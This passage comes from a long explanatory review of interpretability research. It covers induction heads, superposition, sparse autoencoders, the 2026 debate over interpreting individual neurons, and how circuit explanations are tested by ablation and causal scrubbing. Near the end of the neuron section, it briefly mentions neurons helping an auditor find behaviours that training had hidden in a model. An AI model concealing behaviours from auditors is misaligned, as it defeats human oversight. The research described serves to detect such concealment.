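The HAPAX model was much worse at copying, but about as good at few-shot tasks, and better when copying could not help. It learned few-shot tasks at a similar point in training, but without the sudden change. Function vector heads still formed and still mattered. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens repeated sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy after 5,000 steps, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not by itself explain the loss of copying.

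The gap between the 50th and 500th tokens got worse as the HAPAX model trained. By that measure, the model appeared to be losing its ability to learn from context. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the gap only from tokens that copying could not predict, the two models' results were statistically indistinguishable, and the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a model must suddenly acquire many strong induction heads before it can do few-shot tasks. In the BERT experiment by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, suppressing an attention pattern during training did leave the model worse at grammar. However, HAPAX only reduced copying. One strong induction head remained, and at the end of training the model still repeated random tokens about a third as accurately as the ordinary model. A stricter version cut that accuracy by 89 per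 cent. When the examples excluded the answer, 26 tasks showed a clear difference between this stricter model and the ordinary one, and the stricter model did better on 16 of them.

Accuracy was low in absolute terms. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, although two further runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. A small amount of induction, learned gradually, might still help function vector heads form. In ordinary training, these heads may also usually develop from induction heads, even though they can form in another way.

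## What parts an explanation should be written in: superposition, features and neurons

Explaining a behaviour mechanistically requires naming the parts of the network that produce it. For induction, researchers could name attention heads, because a transformer is already divided into them. The MLP layers, which hold most of the weights in a typical transformer, are divided into neurons. But for several years most interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to use, because a single neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. They looked instead for *features*, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, and trained extra networks to find them. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed.

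### Why a mechanism needs units

A useful explanation needs parts that can each be described by a short statement, such as "this head copies the name it attends to", that holds for many inputs. If a part did unrelated jobs on different prompts, no short statement about it would be reliable, and the explanation would become a list of individual cases.

Many neurons seem to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to inputs that seem unrelated. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early network for classifying images, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, researchers at Anthropic found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2, but according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, these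 explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons.

A bad description of a part does not prove that the part is a bad choice for an explanation. In Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study, some transistors looked specific to Donkey Kong, but the chip's designers could easily have used those same transistors to explain how the chip works.

### More features than dimensions

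The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features.

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "cat" by raising both of them, and "car" by raising the first and lowering the second. Each neuron responds to both features, so each is polysemantic. But the two features' directions are at right angles, so a later layer can recover "cat" exactly by adding the two activations, and "car" by subtracting the second from the first. The layer represents two features in two dimensions, so it has no superposition.

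In 2022 Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to study when superposition occurs. Its input *x* is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. A matrix *W* compresses this list into fewer dimensions, and the transposed matrix *W*ᵀ expands it again. Training adjusts *W* and a list of offsets *b*, called biases, to bring the output as close as possible to the input:

output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

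ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. We can picture each column of *W* as an arrow whose direction represents one feature. The product *W*ᵀ*W* contains the overlap between every pair of arrows. If the arrows have length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for an arrow with itself and 0 for two arrows at right angles.

Now take five features and two dimensions. The network could give two of the features a dimension each and ignore the other three. Alternatively, it could space five arrows evenly around a circle, 72° apart. Neighbouring arrows then overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and arrows two places apart by cos 144° = −0.809. A bias of −0.309 on every output cancels the overlap between neighbours:

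| Feature | Output when only feature 1 is active | Output when features 1 and 3 are active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 | 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so 0 |
| 2 | 0.309 − 0.309 = 0 | 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 |
| 3 | −0.809 − 0.309 = −1.118, so 0 | −0.809 + 1 − 0.309 = −0.118, so 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 − 0.309 = −1.118, so 0 | −0.809 + 0.309 − 0.309 = −0.809, so 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 − 0.309 = 0 | 0.309 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.809, so 0 |

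When only feature 1 is active, the output correctly shows feature 1, but at a strength of 0.691 instead of 1, which longer arrows and a larger bias would fix. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the output misses both and shows feature 2, which is absent. This happens because the arrows for features 1 and 3 mostly cancel, and what remains points toward feature 2. Neighbouring features don't have this problem. When features 1 and 2 are both active, for example, each comes out at exactly 1. The output is right for five of the ten possible pairs and wrong for the other five.

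Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Among inputs with at least one active feature, about 98 per cent have exactly one, so errors are rare and the network can represent three extra features. If each feature is active half the time, 84 per cent of those inputs have two or more, and errors would be frequent. Accordingly, when features were common, the trained toy models kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. They packed in more when features were rare, often in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons, and the switch to superposition was abrupt.

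Real layers have far more than two dimensions. In a space with a thousand dimensions, many more than a thousand arrows can be almost at right angles to one another, so any two interfere only slightly. The interference still adds up when many features are active at once.

The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, but not that superposition is why real neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues considered observations of these polysemantic neurons the best check on whether the toy model was realistic, so the check depended heavily on whether researchers had interpreted the neurons correctly.

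### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy model, the researchers chose the features themselves. In a language model, nobody has a list of the features or knows their directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to find both. It rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. If *a* is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates

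*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>) and *â* = *W*<sub>2</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>2</sub>.

The list *f* records how strongly each dictionary item is active. It is usually much longer than *a*, but most of its entries should be zero. The columns of *W*<sub>2</sub> are the items' directions, and *â* is the reconstruction of *a*. Training typically minimises the squared error between *a* and *â*, plus a penalty on the sum of the entries in *f*. The penalty discourages the autoencoder from using many items at once.

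In 2023 a team at Anthropic applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer and obtained thousands of dictionary items, many of which were easier to describe than the neurons. Researchers then trained autoencoders on much larger models, and dictionary items became the usual parts for circuits that involve MLP layers. But there are several reasons to doubt that these items are the model's own parts.

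The reconstruction is never exact, so the explanation leaves out the part of the model's computation that depends on the difference between *a* and *â*. In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that reconstruction errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size.

Researchers can measure how much an autoencoder's reconstruction loses by substituting it for a layer's activations and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time typically made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying a circuit means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could make predictions even worse. His figures came from extrapolating a general relationship between computation and loss, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability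 work at Google DeepMind, replied that the right relationship for a given model is hard to establish.

Published scores often made the damage look small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 normally, 10 with a layer set to zero, and 2.4 with the autoencoder in place. The autoencoder is said to have "recovered" 95 per cent of the loss, because it avoids 7.6 of the 8 points added by zeroing the layer. Yet a rise from 2 to 2.4 could cancel most of the benefit of a very expensive training run. Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed with Bushnaq that such scores are misleadingly high.

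The penalty on active items also shapes the dictionary in ways that don't reflect the model. Suppose the dictionary has one item for "animal" and another for "elephant". A text about elephants should activate both. But the penalty is lower if the elephant item's direction includes the animal direction and the animal item stays off. The animal item then responds to every animal except elephants, and anyone who relies on its label will be wrong about elephants. Researchers call this *feature absorption*.

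In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one item with several narrower ones. A single item for legal text might become separate items for contracts, court rulings and statutes. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so the number of parts in the explanation depends partly on that choice. Autoencoders of the same size trained on the same model also find partly different items when training starts from different random seeds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that autoencoders can produce plausible findings even in networks with random weights.

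Another doubt is whether a feature is a direction at all. If it is, lengthening a vector should give more of the same feature, and adding two vectors should give both features. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of vectors that each made the model perform one task but, when added together, made it perform an unrelated one. These results show that a direction's meaning can change with its strength. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, however, so they do not show that a model's ordinary activations behave this way.

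Nanda guessed in 2024 that autoencoders could be a helpful tool despite these faults. An autoencoder's dictionary can show that a layer contains information about contracts or elephants, but it is much weaker evidence about how the layer's neurons computed that information, because the neurons do not appear in the explanation.

### The 2026 case for neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features and found that neurons were equally sparse. It used this result to trace circuits through MLP neurons without training a second network.

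The dispute became widely known in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had helped find that evidence. He describes the essay as informal and its main claim as a working hypothesis.

His argument begins with InceptionV1. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the reaction to the essay, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a single feature that nobody had recognised, a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

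Another well-known example was a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found it in 2019, concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons from which later neurons could recover it. That would be superposition in the sense of the toy model. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

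Cammarata's most direct test was to retrain InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broad categories, such as all cars, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If neurons respond to unrelated things because a network has too few of them, those in the small versions should have done so.

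This is good evidence that lack of space did not cause the tangle in InceptionV1. But it concerns only one design of image classifier, and what counts as easy to interpret is partly a matter of judgement.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in current models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign, or *pole*, separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in one small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

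Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which the range of inputs a neuron detects grows in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These inputs would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but its training history connects them. In this case, explaining how training produced the neuron also makes its mechanism easier to describe.

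### Removing, predicting and simulating neurons

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. On each run of the model, they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the experts, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. This means that on any one token, a small minority of neurons have most of the effect. It does not mean that 92.2 per cent of neurons are useless, because the set of removed neurons changes from token to token.

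They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by these connections. Each group, or *mode*, represents a distinct role. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception was a neuron for Colorado, which had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

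Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each one, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random text.
- A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed the neuron and put these estimates in its place, which undid 73 per cent of the damage that a substitute could have repaired. This test covered only the neuron's strong activations.
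- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is especially persuasive because a description that only summarised the examples an agent had already seen would be unlikely to produce a stronger response than 10 billion tokens of existing text.

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same vector to the running sum, multiplied by its activation, so the activation changes only the strength and sign of that contribution.

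One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It raises the score of "John" in both cases, because the software is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. The neuron would be classed as polysemantic if judged by its inputs alone, and an automatic description of what made it fire did not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

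They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. This answers a separate objection to writing explanations in terms of neurons, that each layer might use its own code.

### What counts as one job

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a neuron's job. The "John" neuron has two jobs if a job is a kind of input, but one if a job is an effect on the output. Tigges and colleagues classify neurons mainly by their role in the computation and only secondarily by similarity between inputs. This is reasonable for explaining how a model works, but it means the 2026 figures do not measure quite the same thing as the 2023 figures. The apparent improvement comes partly from better tools and newer models, and partly from a different definition of "polysemantic".

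Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately has a similar effect. If a neuron's positive activations meant "car" and its negative ones meant "poetry", it would count as two poles, each with a single meaning, although someone counting whole neurons could call it polysemantic.

Researchers also have to choose how weak an activation must be before they ignore it. Cammarata acknowledges that his 90 per cent figure varies with this threshold. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to "MAGA" hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He considers these weaker responses related to each neuron's main job, and thinks a single score for how clean a network is should be only a rough guide. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are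 above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Their descriptions of neurons are also most precise for strong activations, so they apply best to a small part of what each neuron does.

The 95 per cent figure depends on the comparison with random text. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado, but its description is "western American states". Nearly every passage that makes it fire fits the description, and hardly any random passages do, so the description would score well despite being far too broad. Comparing passages about Colorado with passages about Utah would expose the mistake. Even a judge with 95 per cent accuracy will produce mostly false positives if the neuron rarely fires. If it fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, only about 2 per cent of the passages the judge flags will be ones that make the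 neuron fire.

The 92.2 per cent figure covers only the neurons in the selected experts, where Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 at each layer, or about 7.8 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the model also has a *shared expert*, which is active on every token and which they left untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the same rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons. A more efficient rule, which ranked all the neurons together, needed 12 per cent to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Most neurons are still dispensable on any given token, but more are needed than the original figure suggests.

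The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in law even if it would respond to other kinds of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used.

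The choice of test text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory should be judged by how well it handles unfamiliar inputs, since unexpected behaviour was a large part of the reason for studying mechanisms. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, nonsense, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A description that works on ordinary web pages could fail on any of these.

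Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to test the findings independently rather than dismiss them, and such tests are possible because the Qwen models are open to anyone. Shone and Dunlap's results, which come from outside the company and use a different model, also give some support.

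### Superposition with describable neurons

The debate mixes three claims: that superposition exists in language models, that people can describe individual neurons, and that describing neurons explains a model's behaviour. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for or against the others.

Describable neurons do not rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its output) but not among the MLP neurons, partly because more has to be compressed into the residual stream. The largest GPT-2, for example, has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, about 307,000 in total, and they all add their outputs to a residual stream of only 1,600 numbers, so their output directions have to overlap. If even a hundredth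 of those neurons represented distinct features, there would be more features than dimensions.

Her other main reason is interference. In the pentagon, two active features were enough to produce a false reading. A network that used superposition at every step would have to keep such errors from building up, and she doubts that correcting them would be worthwhile. This is an argument about what training should favour, not a measurement, though the toy models of Elhage and colleagues could perform at least some computations in superposition.

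Cammarata's evidence is mainly about neurons. It undermines the best-known examples of superposition in InceptionV1 and weakens the case for inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons. It does not show that the residual stream of a language model has a separate dimension for every feature.

### From described neurons to an explained behaviour

A complete set of neuron descriptions would list the parts of a mechanism but not the connections between them, which superposition in the residual stream makes harder to work out. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the weights can imply a strong connection between two unrelated parts, because all components communicate through the same limited number of dimensions. In the pentagon, features 1 and 2 overlap by 0.309 because there is no room to separate them. Turner and colleagues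 call such connections *interference weights* if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and these would remain even if every part were described perfectly.

Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many of the connections implied by Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features they link were never active together. A diagram drawn from the weights alone would therefore include many connections that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. Researchers can leave these out by checking which features are active together, but the diagram then depends on the text they used.

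The number of parts is a further obstacle. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one had to keep on every token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
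| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

An account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts a single token would run to 286,000 lines if it gave each neuron one line. Explaining one behaviour should take far fewer, since most of those neurons probably contribute to other aspects of the prediction. Even so, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can see what kind of information each contributes. That does not explain how the contributions combine to produce the right answer.

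The main objections from other researchers concern this step from describing neurons to explaining models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how leading models work. Potts's description fits Cammarata's essay better than the later papers, which include ablations and predictions that could have failed. Nanda's objection is harder to answer, because a model could have perfectly describable neurons and still combine them in ways nobody can follow. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question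 how much combinations of neurons matter.

Neuron descriptions can be useful before anyone settles which parts an explanation should be written in. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, then used them for safety tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. For tasks like these, it is enough to know that a neuron tracks or influences something, without knowing the whole mechanism it belongs to.

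## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A proposed circuit or set of neuron descriptions is a hypothesis about a network, and it can sound convincing but be wrong. Researchers usually test it by changing something inside the network and checking whether the explanation predicts the result. The best-known tests come from work on the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

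### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured performance on this task by the logit difference, which is the model's pre-softmax score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

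They traced the behaviour backwards, looking first for attention heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads. At each step they replaced a head's contribution along one route with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names. This led them to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | What its heads do in the example |
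|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | Use that record at the second "John" to signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Duplicate-token heads | Send a similar signal by attending directly from the second "John" to the first |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
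| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name and copy it |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Together these heads find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, *C* \ *K* the circuit without some set of heads *K*, and *F*(*C*) the average logit difference when only the circuit works normally. To run the circuit alone, they replaced each excluded head's activation with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names.

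**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model, so this gap should be small:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

The gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's performance. This figure compares only outputs. It also depends on the MLP layers, which the researchers left intact and did not explain. The model could not do the task without the MLP layers that follow the first one.

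**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set *K* within the circuit, this gap should be small:

|*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)|

Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit containing only one route is faithful. But if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still produces the answer, which shows that the circuit was incomplete.

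The circuit's 26 heads can form about 67 million sets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Removing random sets or whole classes gave small gaps. They then chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's normal logit difference, so the circuit failed their own test. The sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the heads had in common.

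**Minimality** requires every head *v* in the circuit to contribute something. For each one, there should be a set *K* of other heads that makes this difference large:

|*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)|

Removing *K* first matters because another head may do the same job as *v* and hide *v*'s contribution. Every head changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later tested six published circuits and found that two approximated the model almost as well after losing 20 per cent of their connections.

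A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. When Wang and colleagues left out the negative and backup name movers, along with some other heads, the faithfulness gap shrank from 0.46 to 0.1. The simpler circuit scored as more faithful even though it omitted heads known to push against the right answer. Removing random sets of heads showed that it was less complete, but the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

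The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Repeating "John" again instead gave an error rate of 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the published explanation did not cover.

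### Right answers from the wrong steps

A circuit can match every output of a network and still misdescribe how the network computes them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which a network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1.

A circuit that contains only A and holds B at 0 gives the right output for both inputs, so it is perfectly faithful, but it implies that the output depends on A alone. If an experimenter sets the input to 1 and forces A to 0, the circuit outputs 0, but the real network still outputs 1 because B is on.

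Researchers can test a proposed internal step by predicting what error the model will make when they change that step. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the example of 17 + 25. Someone adding by hand gets 12 from the units and carries a 1. If certain features in a language model hold this carried 1, replacing them with the same features from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

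A model that had memorised the answer to every sum would also output 42 before the change, but we would have no reason to expect it to output 32 afterwards. The predicted wrong answer is therefore much better evidence for the carrying step than the right answer is. Such tests are central to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network.

### Causal scrubbing

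Causal scrubbing applies the same idea to all the steps in an explanation at once. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, present it as a way to test hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. The test works as follows:

1. The researcher specifies which properties of the input each part responds to.
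2. If two inputs share those properties, the part's activations on them should be interchangeable.
3. The researcher replaces each activation with one from a randomly chosen input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For a part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, any input will do.
4. The more of the model's performance survives, the better the hypothesis fits.

For example, one might claim that the duplicate-token and induction heads signal where the repeated name first appeared but not what the name is. If so, their activations should be interchangeable between a sentence about Mary and John and one about Anna and Peter, as long as the repeated name is in the same place in both.

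Wang and colleagues tested this claim by patching. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When the replacement outputs signalled a different position, the effect was at least 88 per cent as large as patching the S-inhibition heads, so these heads mainly signal position.

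Researchers often report causal scrubbing results as a percentage of loss recovered, as they do for sparse autoencoders. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

Ordinary faithfulness tests leave a circuit's parts unchanged, whereas causal scrubbing also tests what the explanation claims about those parts. But a vague hypothesis can pass easily. If it treats no two inputs as equivalent, no activations are replaced and it scores 100 per cent. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis allowed many replacements.

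The full method also takes a lot of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. Like any test on sampled inputs, it also can't guarantee that the explanation holds for other inputs, whereas a mathematical proof could.

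### How the ablation changes the score

Most researchers use simpler ablations. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect-object circuit under different procedures to see how much the choice matters.

The original 87 per cent came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced signals on individual connections, which fits the published circuit diagram better, the typical score was well over 100 per cent. Scores fell when they used activations from another prompt rather than averages, or ablated heads at every position in the sentence. Depending on the procedure, the circuit could appear to outperform the model or to favour the wrong name.

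The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences first or calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the first method gives the circuit 100 per cent. The second gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit resembled the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Some individual scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

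Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different tasks. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes even the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only the information about which name it should be. A circuit for choosing between two names may therefore pass the second test and fail the first, and neither result is a mistake.

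Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Ablating it by replacing its activations with those from another input changes nothing, but setting them to zero destroys information the program needs. An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three automatic methods could not fully recover the circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit to match the type of ablation used, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

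### Higher scores for worse circuits

Some problems remain even when the ablation matches the question. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts. They then ran each circuit on 100 new prompts and counted how often it gave the model's answer or, on one task, a correct answer.

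Researchers compared circuits that four automatic discovery methods found for four tasks in ordinary language models. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these reversals were small, and the average loss was less than two percentage points for each method.

Some errors were much larger when the researchers set excluded signals to zero. In one model with a known mechanism, they compared the correct circuit with altered versions of it. The altered version scored higher in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, although in those cases it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

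Geng and colleagues propose that ablation changes the conditions in which a circuit works. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from parts outside it, and replacing those signals can disrupt one circuit more than another. To test this, they restored some of the outside signals to their normal values in 100 wrongly ranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96. In 60 pairs, restoring about a twentieth of the available groups of connections was enough.

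This is good evidence that the altered signals contributed to the errors. But the researchers tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair, so the result does not mean that restoring any selection would work. A circuit could also pass their test of which circuit is better without following the model's internal steps, because the test compares outputs under ablation.

### Compensation after a removal

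Ablation can also change what the remaining parts of the network do. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to supply the missing name, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like ordinary name movers and the rest had done other things.

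This kind of compensation is called the hydra effect, and it can make an important head look unimportant. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

### Descriptions that fail on new text

A description of a neuron usually comes from the texts that activate it most strongly, so it depends on which texts the researcher searched. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons in BERT that seemed to represent one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. They called this an interpretability illusion. Each description fitted the examples it was based on but not the neuron's behaviour in general.

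The circuit researchers find can also depend on the examples they use. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones, or adding and removing a few, can produce a substantially different circuit. Even rewording the prompts that define a behaviour can have this effect. Researchers therefore need to test a circuit on examples they did not use to find it.

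### Patching a dormant pathway

Activation patching can give a misleading result by switching on something the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in a layer instead of all its activations.

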